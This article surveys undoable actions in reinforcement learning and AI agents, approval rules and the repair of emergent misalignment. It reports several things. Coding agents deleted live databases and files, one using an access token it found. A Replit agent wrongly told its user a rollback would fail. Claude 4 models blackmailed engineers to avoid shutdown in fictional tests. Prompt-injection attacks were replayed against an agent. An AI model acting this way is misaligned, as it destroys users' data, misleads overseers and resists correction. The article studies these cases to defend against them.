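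The weakness of this method is that it still needs some manual resets. An untrained reset policy misjudges what it can undo, and it learns from cases in which it fails and a person has to step in. That is tolerable when a puck has slid off a table, but if the first failure is a fatal crash, the policy can learn from it only after someone has died.

The ability to return home is also a poor guide to harm to others, unless the description of "home" includes them. A car can knock down a cyclist and still drive back to its garage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) addresses a wider range of effects by penalising an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. A simpler penalty, for being unable to restore one particular earlier state, does not reflect the size of the damage. Once a robot has broken one vase, it can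 no longer restore that state, so breaking ten more adds nothing to the penalty. Relative reachability penalises each further loss, but a large enough reward for the task can still outweigh the penalty.

### Budgets for harm

Another common method gives the agent a separate measure of cost and a limit on it. If cₜ is the cost at step t, a *constrained* problem asks for the highest reward subject to

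E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ B

where E stands for the average over possible runs. If each collision costs 1 and B is 0.1 per trip, the agent may have one collision every ten trips. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a policy can stay within its budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. Its remedy is to turn the remaining budget and time into a limit on the cost of each action.

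A budget makes sense for wear on a machine's joints, where a little damage is acceptable, but not for collisions with people. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) treats a budget of zero as a separate and simpler case, because the agent does not have to track how much of the budget is left. A zero budget is also much stricter than a small one. Costs are never negative, so if their average is zero, the probability of any violation is also zero.

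Methods that impose a limit at every step come closer to a safety property, but their guarantees vary. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) bounds the *expected* violation at each step, which still allows a rare severe one. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates methods that are safe only after training has converged from methods that are safe during training. An agent trained with a method that is safe only after convergence may crash thousands of times before it meets its limit, so it has to learn in a simulator.

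### Doing nothing when unsure

An agent without a mentor can sometimes abstain. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step, the agent either follows that policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but could be a huge loss, or does nothing, for a reward of 0. Similar situations give similar rewards.

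Two results show that caution is necessary but has limits. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no agent can do well, because it has no safe way to find out whether acting would help.

Their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situations and never acts outside it. It acts inside the boundary until it has evidence that acting is harmful in that neighbourhood. For a run of a million steps, the boundary is at a distance of ln 1,000,000, or about 14. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, the worst single loss inside the boundary is about 14L. The agent thus risks mistakes that are bad but tolerable over the whole run. Its average regret approaches zero for any fixed distribution of situations, though again slowly when there are many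 dimensions.

Liaw and Plaut concede that no error in their model is strictly irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. The model therefore fits investing better than surgery. It also assumes that doing nothing is always safe, but a car stopped on a level crossing is in danger.

### Learning with an undo button

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, describe an agent that estimates the probability that it can return to its previous state after each action, and penalises actions with a low estimate. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the agent goes back to the state it was in before it acted.

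They tested this on two standard toy problems, running each agent for 100,000 episodes. In Cliff Walking, an agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff. In Taxi, the agent has to pick up and deliver a passenger, and loses points for trying to do either in the wrong place.

| Average per episode | Ordinary learner | With rollback and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking: falls | 2.209 | 0.0037 |
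| Cliff Walking: total reward | −399.8 | −179.8 |
| Taxi: illegal actions | 110.2 | 0.07 |
| Taxi: total reward | −1,652.9 | −567.1 |

Falls dropped by 99.8%, and total reward improved by 55% in Cliff Walking and 65.7% in Taxi. Rollback accounts for all of the gain, since rollback alone improved the rewards slightly more, by 56.2% and 66.6%. The penalties alone made both agents perform worse than the ordinary learner.

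In Taxi, the agent used 111.5 rollbacks per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions that the ordinary learner committed. It seems to have gone on attempting illegal actions about as often as that learner did, while the rollbacks kept them from counting. The agent decides whether to go back only after it observes an action's result, so it has to take a bad action, such as stepping off the cliff, to find out that it is bad.

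Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes access to the previous state, which is realistic in a simulated grid but can be hard to arrange in a real system. If a complete rollback is possible, learning by trial and error is safe and the ordinary theory of regret applies. A designer who wants to rely on rollback has to establish which of the agent's actions it reverses.

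## Which actions of AI agents can be undone

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

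1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when its credentials failed.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.
3. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete volumes.
4. It sent Railway a single command, which deleted the live database and the backups stored on the same volume. This took nine seconds.

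The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, who announced the recovery on Sunday, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). The restoration was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters.

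Whether the deletion could be undone therefore depended on who was trying to undo it. Neither the agent nor PocketOS could recover the data, but Railway could. Nobody could undo the disruption to the rental companies that Saturday.

A developer reported a worse outcome in September 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays the claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The agent was rebuilding a test copy of the project, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The copy contained 614 Windows folders that pointed to the live files. When the agent cleared the copy, it followed these pointers and deleted the files they led to. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of every file. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their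 contents. Damore, in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, describes the history as unrecoverable and notes that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

This account rests on one developer's Reddit post, since deleted, whereas PocketOS and Railway both confirmed the PocketOS incident. Such stories need checking. The broadcaster TV4, for example, denied losing edited footage to a rogue agent, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. If the September account is accurate, the main difference from PocketOS is that no copy existed beyond the agent's reach. In November, Claude deleted a year of a law professor's lecture notes, but he recovered them through the file-storage service Dropbox, according to Warwick (2026), in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's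 entire syllabus*.

### The agent's context and the outside world

An agent built on a language model works from a *context*, the text containing its instructions, its earlier steps and their results. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes this context from the state of the outside world. Software can always rewind the context by deleting its latest part, but this does not change files, bookings or messages.

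Rewinding an agent's context without undoing its actions can cause harm. Suppose an agent pays a $500 invoice and then gets confused, so its operator rewinds the context to a point before the payment. The agent now has no record of the payment and may pay again. One remedy is ACRFence, which keeps a separate record of irreversible effects and uses it to limit what an agent may retry after a rewind.

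Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the outside world:

- Idempotent: the action changes nothing, such as reading a file.
- Reversible: another action undoes it exactly. Deleting a newly created file is their example.
- Compensable: nothing undoes it exactly, but a further action leads to an acceptable state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible: no compensation exists, or it would cost too much. Deleting unique data without a backup belongs here.

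The term "idempotent" is misleading here. Programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and deleting a file meets that condition. If a designer let an agent run every idempotent command freely, the agent could delete files.

### Sagas and half-finished tasks

Database engineers had to find ways to undo changes long before AI agents existed. A database can group several changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the transaction fails halfway, the database restores the state from before it began, which is called a rollback. This works because the database keeps other users from acting on the changes until the transaction is complete. The method is impractical for tasks that take hours, because other users would have to wait that long, and no database can hold back changes in another company's system.

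In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed *sagas* for long processes. A saga consists of short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect at once. Each Tᵢ has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. If the saga fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

For example, an agent might arrange a business trip in four steps, the last of which fails because no meeting room is free:

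| Step | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the last hotel room | Cancel free of charge | The hotel may have turned another guest away |
| 2. Buy a train ticket | Return it for a refund | A $30 fee |
| 3. Email the client an arrival time | Send a correction | The client has read both emails |
| 4. Book a meeting room | None needed, since it failed | Nothing |

If the agent stops after step 4, the hotel room and ticket remain booked for a meeting that will not take place, and the client still expects a visitor. If it compensates, the result is acceptable but differs from the starting point. A compensation can also fail, for example because the refund service is down, so the system has to keep trying.

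The guarantee that a saga eventually either finishes or cleans up is a liveness property. It does not protect a safety property such as "the client never receives a wrong arrival time", which step 3 violates. Reordering the steps would help more than improving the compensation, because if the agent books the meeting room first, it discovers the problem before it has done anything that needs undoing.

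Zhai and colleagues apply these ideas to users who change their instructions while an agent is working. Their algorithm, the Revision Absorber, has four steps:

1. Find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions.
2. Rewind the context to just before that action.
3. Reverse or compensate what the agent has done since then, as far as possible.
4. Plan the rest of the task again.

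In simulated tasks such as planning an event, the algorithm produced results as good as starting over while wasting 14.6 times fewer steps. Zhai and colleagues prove that it picks the most efficient point to roll back to, but the proof compares that choice only with other rollback points. The algorithm undoes everything after the conflict, including actions that still fit the new instructions. If the traveller asked for a different hotel after step 3, it would return a train ticket that was still usable and send the client an unnecessary correction.

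Their central claim is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, no amount of planning can fully satisfy those wishes. This follows from the definition of "irreversible", but in practice it means that whether an action can be undone can depend on the service the agent uses rather than on how capable the model is. For example, an email service that holds each message for ten minutes lets the agent cancel it during that time, which a more capable model could not do on its own.

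### Five classes and three conditions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a finer classification for the *tools* through which agents act, such as functions that edit a file or issue a refund. Each class comes with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
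| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without authorisation |

Exact restoration, which R1 requires, depends on three conditions:

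- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent, or whoever it acts for, already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS failed the second condition because only Railway could restore the off-site copy. The developer in September failed the first condition. A hospital that publishes a diagnosis by mistake fails the third, even if it has a perfect copy of the original web page.

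The classifier checks a tool's arguments as well as its name, because the same tool may preview a change or carry it out. If a call has several effects, the highest class applies, and a call the classifier does not recognise counts as R4. Looking read-only is not enough to lower a call's class, because a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can still call a function that changes data.

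Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Most of the tools only read data. Of the 203 that change something, 57% are irreversible and 15% are restorable. These figures don't reflect how often agents use each tool.

The labels are uncertain. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, rated 148 of the tools, agreeing with the existing label for 75, choosing a higher class for 67 and a lower one for 6. An AI had proposed 139 of these ratings before Sufi approved them. The comparison therefore doesn't measure accuracy or independent agreement, but it does show how much the labels depend on assumptions. The sample contained all 31 tools labelled R1, yet Sufi gave only two tools that rating. Almost no change is exactly restorable if we assume that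 an outsider may already have seen it.

### Would the rule have stopped harmful actions?

To test approval rules, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had carried out simulated tasks. In 949 of these runs, the designers of the test had planted malicious instructions in material that the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible. They then counted where each rule would have made the agent ask for approval:

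| Rule | Harmful actions held for approval, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs with no request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The *session guard* tracks what the agent has done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. Opening a web page counts as such an action, because an agent can leak a password by putting it in the address it requests.

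The third rule held 11 more harmful actions than the much simpler read/write rule only because of this treatment of web pages. When Waghmare and Sufi counted opening a page as ordinary reading, both rules held 18. In this test, the advantage came from remembering what the agent had read, and sorting tools by reversibility did not increase the number of harmful actions held.

A replay also cannot show whether a person would have refused the harmful requests, or what the agent would have done after a refusal. The perfect score covers 29 selected cases from one old model, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

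### How restoring a snapshot can destroy a colleague's work

Suppose an agent wrongly edits the first paragraph of a shared document, and a colleague then corrects the fifth. If the agent undoes its mistake by restoring a snapshot from before its edit, the correction disappears too. Waghmare and Sufi tried three methods of recovery on four versions of such a file:

- Restoring the whole snapshot removed the agent's edit but erased the colleague's work every time.
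- Restoring the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit kept the colleague's work, but left the mistake for a person to fix.
- A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the mistake and kept the colleague's work. If both edits were on the same line, it also left the decision to a person.

The usual way to undo the latest *commit* (a saved set of changes) in Git is to move the project back by one commit. If a colleague has committed something since the agent did, this removes the colleague's commit from the current history and leaves the agent's in place. Similarly, if an agent creates a database table by mistake and a colleague adds a row to it, deleting the table also erases the row. The database then looks exactly as it did before the agent acted.

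A test of an undo has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived. Comparing the restored state with the original is not enough, because an undo that erased later work would pass. For a single value, a conditional undo can meet both requirements. If an agent changed a price from $40 to $4, the undo command should be "set the price to $40 if it is still $4". If a colleague has since set it to $45, the command does nothing. Waghmare and Sufi tested such conditional updates in a small database, and they preserved later changes in every case.

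Railway's recovery of the PocketOS data raised the same issue. People had rebuilt bookings by hand on Saturday, and overwriting the working database with Friday's copy would have erased them.

### What different systems restore

Waghmare and Sufi's classifier does not restore anything itself. It can require a backup before an action and keep the class from being lowered if there is none, but the operator has to supply the backup and the means of restoring it. In their experiments, the test software provided both.

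POLAR, a system from 2026, also checks actions before they run. It searches for a sequence of actions that would undo a proposed call, and rejects the call if it scores too low on reversibility. This avoids having to label every tool by hand, but it relies on the undo sequence working when needed. Even a documented undo method can fail. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled committing in Git as R1 because it has such a method. When they tested the method during an unfinished merge of two versions, it restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

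For transactional agents, recovery is part of the task. SagaLLM adds compensating transactions to plans that several agents carry out together. After a failure, these transactions are meant to reach an acceptable state, which may differ from the original one. The Revision Absorber restores the agent's context exactly and the outside world as far as the tools allow. Neither method can recall a message that somebody has read. ACRFence leaves such irreversible effects in place and prevents the agent from repeating them.

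### Should an agent's freedom depend on reversibility?

A rule that agents must ask before taking an irreversible action is useful because no one has to predict whether an agent is making a mistake. The operator only has to know whether a mistake could be undone. Asking first also lets the operator decide later, with more information.

Suppose that an action is a mistake with probability p, that a mistake costs L including any cost of undoing it, and that asking a person costs c. If the person always spots mistakes, asking is worthwhile when

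p × L > c

If an action has a 1% chance of being a mistake and asking a person first costs $1, an agent should ask when the expected loss is more than $1. A file edit that would take $20 of work to reverse has an expected loss of 20 cents, so the agent should go ahead. It should ask before deleting a $5,000 data set that has no backup, because the expected loss is $50.

Reversibility matters here only because it affects L, so it cannot replace a judgement of severity, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. Their scheme, for example, places any deliberate message to an outsider in R4, so an email assistant would need authorisation to send even a harmless one such as "Thanks, see you at three".

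#### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many approval requests tend to approve them without reading them. The session guard would have triggered about 1.6 requests per ordinary run, or almost 80 a day for an assistant that handles 50 tasks a day. The guard would have interrupted 85% of the ordinary runs that had originally succeeded.

These interruptions may still be worthwhile. The guard held 29 harmful actions and the high-severity rule held 9, so the guard prevents more harm if the share of harmful requests that people spot under it is at least 31% of the share they spot under the high-severity rule. Nobody has measured whether it would be. The review of the tool labels is not encouraging, since Sufi approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches, and at least one suggestion had overlooked that a tool could write to a file.

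An agent needs to ask for approval less often when more of its actions can be undone. Saving a copy of a file before each edit, the obvious method, removed only one of the 1,904 requests in the replay. Few of the recorded actions were private file edits of the kind a copy can protect.

Delaying destructive actions looks more promising. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface and to backups, so customers can undo a deletion without Railway's help, and nobody has to approve deletions in advance. The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake within 48 hours, and it is unsuitable for data that should be deleted immediately, such as a file of leaked passwords.

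#### Misclassification

The same action can be reversible in one setting and irreversible in another. Waghmare and Sufi typed an unsaved draft into a plain text box, closed the browser tab and reopened it. The draft came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers.

Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. Deleted files often remain on a disk until something overwrites them, but many solid-state drives clear them soon after deletion. The CyberSec Guru, a security website, reports a case in which an agent's deletion script ran for four minutes. By then the drive had erased the files' contents, and recovery software could list only their names.

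An agent's own judgement is a poor basis for classifying actions as reversible. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain the deletion, it said it had guessed that only the staging environment would be affected. This explanation may not reflect what caused the action, but the guess it describes was wrong. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit made the opposite mistake after deleting live data, telling its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway.

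Toolmakers' labels cannot fully replace a separate assessment of whether a tool's actions can be undone. The Model Context Protocol lets toolmakers label a tool as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into reversibility classes, the result differed from their own classification for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. For 61 of those 118 tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask before acting.

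Even perfect labels on tools would not cover actions that an agent takes without a labelled tool. The PocketOS agent sent its command directly to Railway, using a token it had found on the user's machine, instead of calling a tool named "delete database". Coding agents do much of their work through such general-purpose commands. A classifier must either treat all of them as irreversible, which would give the user too many requests to approve, or predict what arbitrary code will do.

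Crane concludes that enforcement has to happen where the command arrives, in the hosting company's interface and in each token's permissions. According to Crane, the agent already had written instructions not to run destructive operations. A token that could only manage domains would have stopped the deletion regardless of what the agent inferred, as would a confirmation step that the agent could not complete by itself.

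#### Harmless steps that do irreversible harm together

Neither reading a private file nor opening a web page changes anything on its own, but an agent that does both may publish the file's contents. The session guard handles this combination because someone anticipated it.

Suppose a company has three copies of a database. The first two deletions are restorable because at least one copy remains, but the third is irreversible. If the rule always assigns "delete a copy" to R1, the agent can delete all three without asking, so the classification has to depend on how many copies are left.

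Small costs can accumulate in the same way. An agent that may cancel any booking for a fee of up to $20 can spend $10,000 on 500 cancellations, each within its limit. A budget for the whole task prevents this, provided that agents working in parallel share it.

A safety filter avoids some of these errors because it tests the state that an action would lead to. For backups, it would test whether a usable copy would still exist after the proposed deletion. The operator can check that by counting copies outside the agent's reach. Leaks are harder to test for, because the filter would have to account for everything the agent has read and every way it could pass that information on.

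## Whether a trained model's safe behaviour can be restored

Operators sometimes have to repair the agent as well as the damage it did. If further training has led a language model to give dangerous advice, its developer can retrain it or go back to an older copy. The model may then behave as well as it did before, but this does not help the people who already followed the advice.

A model's *tendency* to behave safely is the share of requests of a given kind that it handles safely. The claim "This model gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in 10,000 health conversations" describes a recoverable property, because it can be false at first and become true later. "This model never gives a user dangerous advice" is a safety property, and a single dangerous answer violates it permanently.

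Suppose a model holds 2,000 health conversations a day, and a faulty update makes it give dangerous advice in 5% of them. Reloading the previous version after three days completely restores the model's earlier tendency to give safe advice, but it doesn't undo the 300 conversations in which the model already gave dangerous advice.

### How narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow field can make it behave badly in many others. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialised data set) using 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions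 unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when models were fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code requested for teaching purposes, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. Mild misalignment appeared even when only some of the answers were wrong (25% for health, 75% for code).

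Wang and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. A model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Training it on bad answers strengthens the malicious characters, because they make those answers more likely, and the model also shows more of their other habits. To test this, they broke the model's internal activity into separate features and found one that was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Amplifying this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

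Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Amplifying single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate nearly back to normal. These results suggest that the fine-tuning leaves the safe behaviour in the model but makes another pattern dominant, which would explain why a little training can restore the safe behaviour. Damping a feature leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged, so the misbehaviour can return when the damping stops.

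### Agents that change themselves

Some agents change without a developer choosing the training data. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) divides an agent into a core model, a memory, tools and an interface that assembles its prompts and interprets its output. A self-evolving agent may retrain the core model or change only the other parts.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SEAgent, an agent that learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks based on its own recent failures. After this practice, it was clearly less safe in most risk categories on a safety benchmark for computer-using agents. The original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but after practising it did neither reliably.

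Shao and colleagues also tried to repair several agents:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After repair | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, through self-made coding tasks | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% | Part of it |
| The memory, through lessons from past coding work | Refusals of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| The workflow, tuned for coding performance | Refusals of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

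The repair for the weights was a short round of safety training. The repair for the memory was an instruction to treat past lessons as references and decide independently. In the workflow, the step that picks the best of several answers had tended to choose more detailed and more harmful ones, so the repair was a safety instruction for that step. None of the three repairs restored the agent's original level of safety, but all were simple first attempts, so the table gives a low estimate of how much can be restored.

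The safety of a model that trained itself for 200 steps declined gradually. In contrast, a simulated customer-service agent with a growing memory behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60 it associated refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed.

An agent that learns from experience can become less safe without being exposed to harmful material. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), household agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks while their core model stayed fixed, yet they went on to respond less safely to harmful instructions.

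### Restoring safe behaviour by retraining

Wang and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on reversing emergent misalignment. They started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it further on correct answers. One version received secure code, from the same field as the bad data, and another received correct health advice. After 35 training steps, or about 120 examples, the rate of misaligned answers on their 44 test questions was 0.1% with secure code (a single ambiguous answer) and 0.5% with health advice.

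The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests, where every kind of misbehaviour declined but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining in the original field reverses more of the bad fine-tuning, while retraining in another field mainly stops its effects from spreading. They caution that their result covers only this type of misalignment.

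Later work has mostly confirmed that retraining helps. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) misaligned three open models with 12 kinds of bad data and retrained them with 12 kinds of good data. Misalignment was low after most kinds of retraining, whichever kind of bad data had caused it.

However, whether retraining restores safe behaviour depends on the fine-tuning method that misaligned the model. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that retraining worked on models misaligned with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the weights. For unknown reasons, retraining occasionally made models less safe if they had been misaligned with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, or with IA3, which rescales a model's internal signals.

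A restored model can also lose its safe behaviour again. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately misaligned and realigned an open model, using financial questions that each had a safe and a risky answer. The model recovered within about 40 examples and then seemed immune to further risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the recovered model again. The paper is unclear about how quickly the model recovers after this correction. Its abstract says that rapid realignment largely disappears, but its account of the corrected runs still describes a trend of realignment. Either way, a developer cannot assume that a repaired model will stay safe if it is later trained on bad data.

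Dubiński and colleagues found the clearest failure to restore safe behaviour fully. They misaligned GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, about 80 times as many as Wang and colleagues had used. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when prompts resembled the insecure-code data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

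Retraining a model after it had learned to misbehave removed most of the misbehaviour, but mixing good and bad data in a single training run hid much more of it, mostly by confining it to certain situations. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard prompts but to 22.3% of prompts that resembled the code data.

### Returning to a saved model

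Developers usually save copies of a model's weights, called *checkpoints*, during training. Loading one restores the earlier weights exactly, which the developer can confirm by comparing two files. Retraining produces a new model, and the developer can learn how it behaves only by testing it.

Returning to a recent checkpoint may be enough to restore a model's safe behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined copies saved at different points in fine-tuning and found that models learn the intended task before they become misaligned. One model became misaligned after 40 steps on insecure code, but its copy from step 8 was still aligned and already did the task as well. In some other cases, restoring alignment meant using a copy that had made only 75–87% of the progress on the task.

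Choosing a checkpoint is harder if safety declines gradually, because no single copy marks where the decline began. Going back far enough to be sure of a safe copy also discards useful learning. In *SEABench* (2026), agents completed 257 of 720 tasks before evolving and 340 after, but their safety failures also increased. An operator who reloads the earlier agents loses that gain of 83 tasks, and so has a reason to delay.

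A checkpoint also cannot restore behaviour that the model never had. When Anthropic's Claude 4 models acted as agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. No later update had made these models unsafe, so Anthropic had no earlier safe version to reload.

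Reloading the right checkpoint restores only the model's weights. If the customer-service agent keeps its memory, it will still find the record of the well-rated refund. In a related test by Shao and colleagues, leading models with such memories took actions that harmed users or their own operators in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the memories. The operator therefore also has to remove the misleading memories, including any copies that other agents have read and stored.

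Tools that an agent writes can also outlast a reload. Shao and colleagues gave agents tasks that led them to write a tool and later reuse it where security mattered. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, often because the tool was flawed. A flawed tool stays in the agent's collection until somebody deletes it. To return an agent to an earlier state, an operator has to save and restore its weights, memory, tools, instructions and workflow together.

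The agent's completed actions also remain after a rollback. Payments and messages need separate remedies, as any agent's outside effects do, and physical damage may have no remedy. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that "rolling back software does not repair a damaged object". If a robot has worn out its gripper while practising, the old weights may even work worse than before, because they were suited to a gripper in good condition.

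### Checking that safe behaviour has returned

After retraining a model, a developer has to judge how safely it tends to behave from a sample of its answers. A good test score is weak evidence that safe behaviour has been restored if the retraining data resembled the test.

Kutasov and colleagues measured this effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Their test placed the model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different data:

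| Training data | Amount, in tokens (pieces of text) | Misaligned behaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like situations, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like situations, with good actions and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

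The last two models did equally well on this test, but the model trained on advice did better in a broader audit of misbehaviour. Its training data was quite different from the test, because users faced the dilemmas and the model only advised them, so it must have learned something that applied beyond its training examples. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, also carried over to new situations. Combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitution training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

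Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on test-like situations. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

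A short calculation shows why. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a repair is general or that it works only on test-like cases. Both kinds of repair would pass a test that resembles the training data, so a pass leaves the odds at 50%. Now suppose that a general repair passes an unfamiliar test 90% of the time and a narrow one 30% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the repair is general to

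0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

Passing several unfamiliar tests would raise confidence that the model's safe behaviour has been restored more than passing one would, if the tests differ from one another. A test no longer adds this confidence for the retrained model if the developer used it to design the retraining.

Testers need far fewer prompts to detect misbehaviour when they know what caused it. For the model that Dubiński and colleagues retrained, about 730 answers to prompts resembling the bad data would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. If only one test prompt in a hundred resembled that data, and the others drew no misaligned answers, the tester would need about 73,000 answers. Developers who do not know what went wrong may have to find the misbehaviour by luck, but those who keep records of their training data can aim their tests at whatever it contained.

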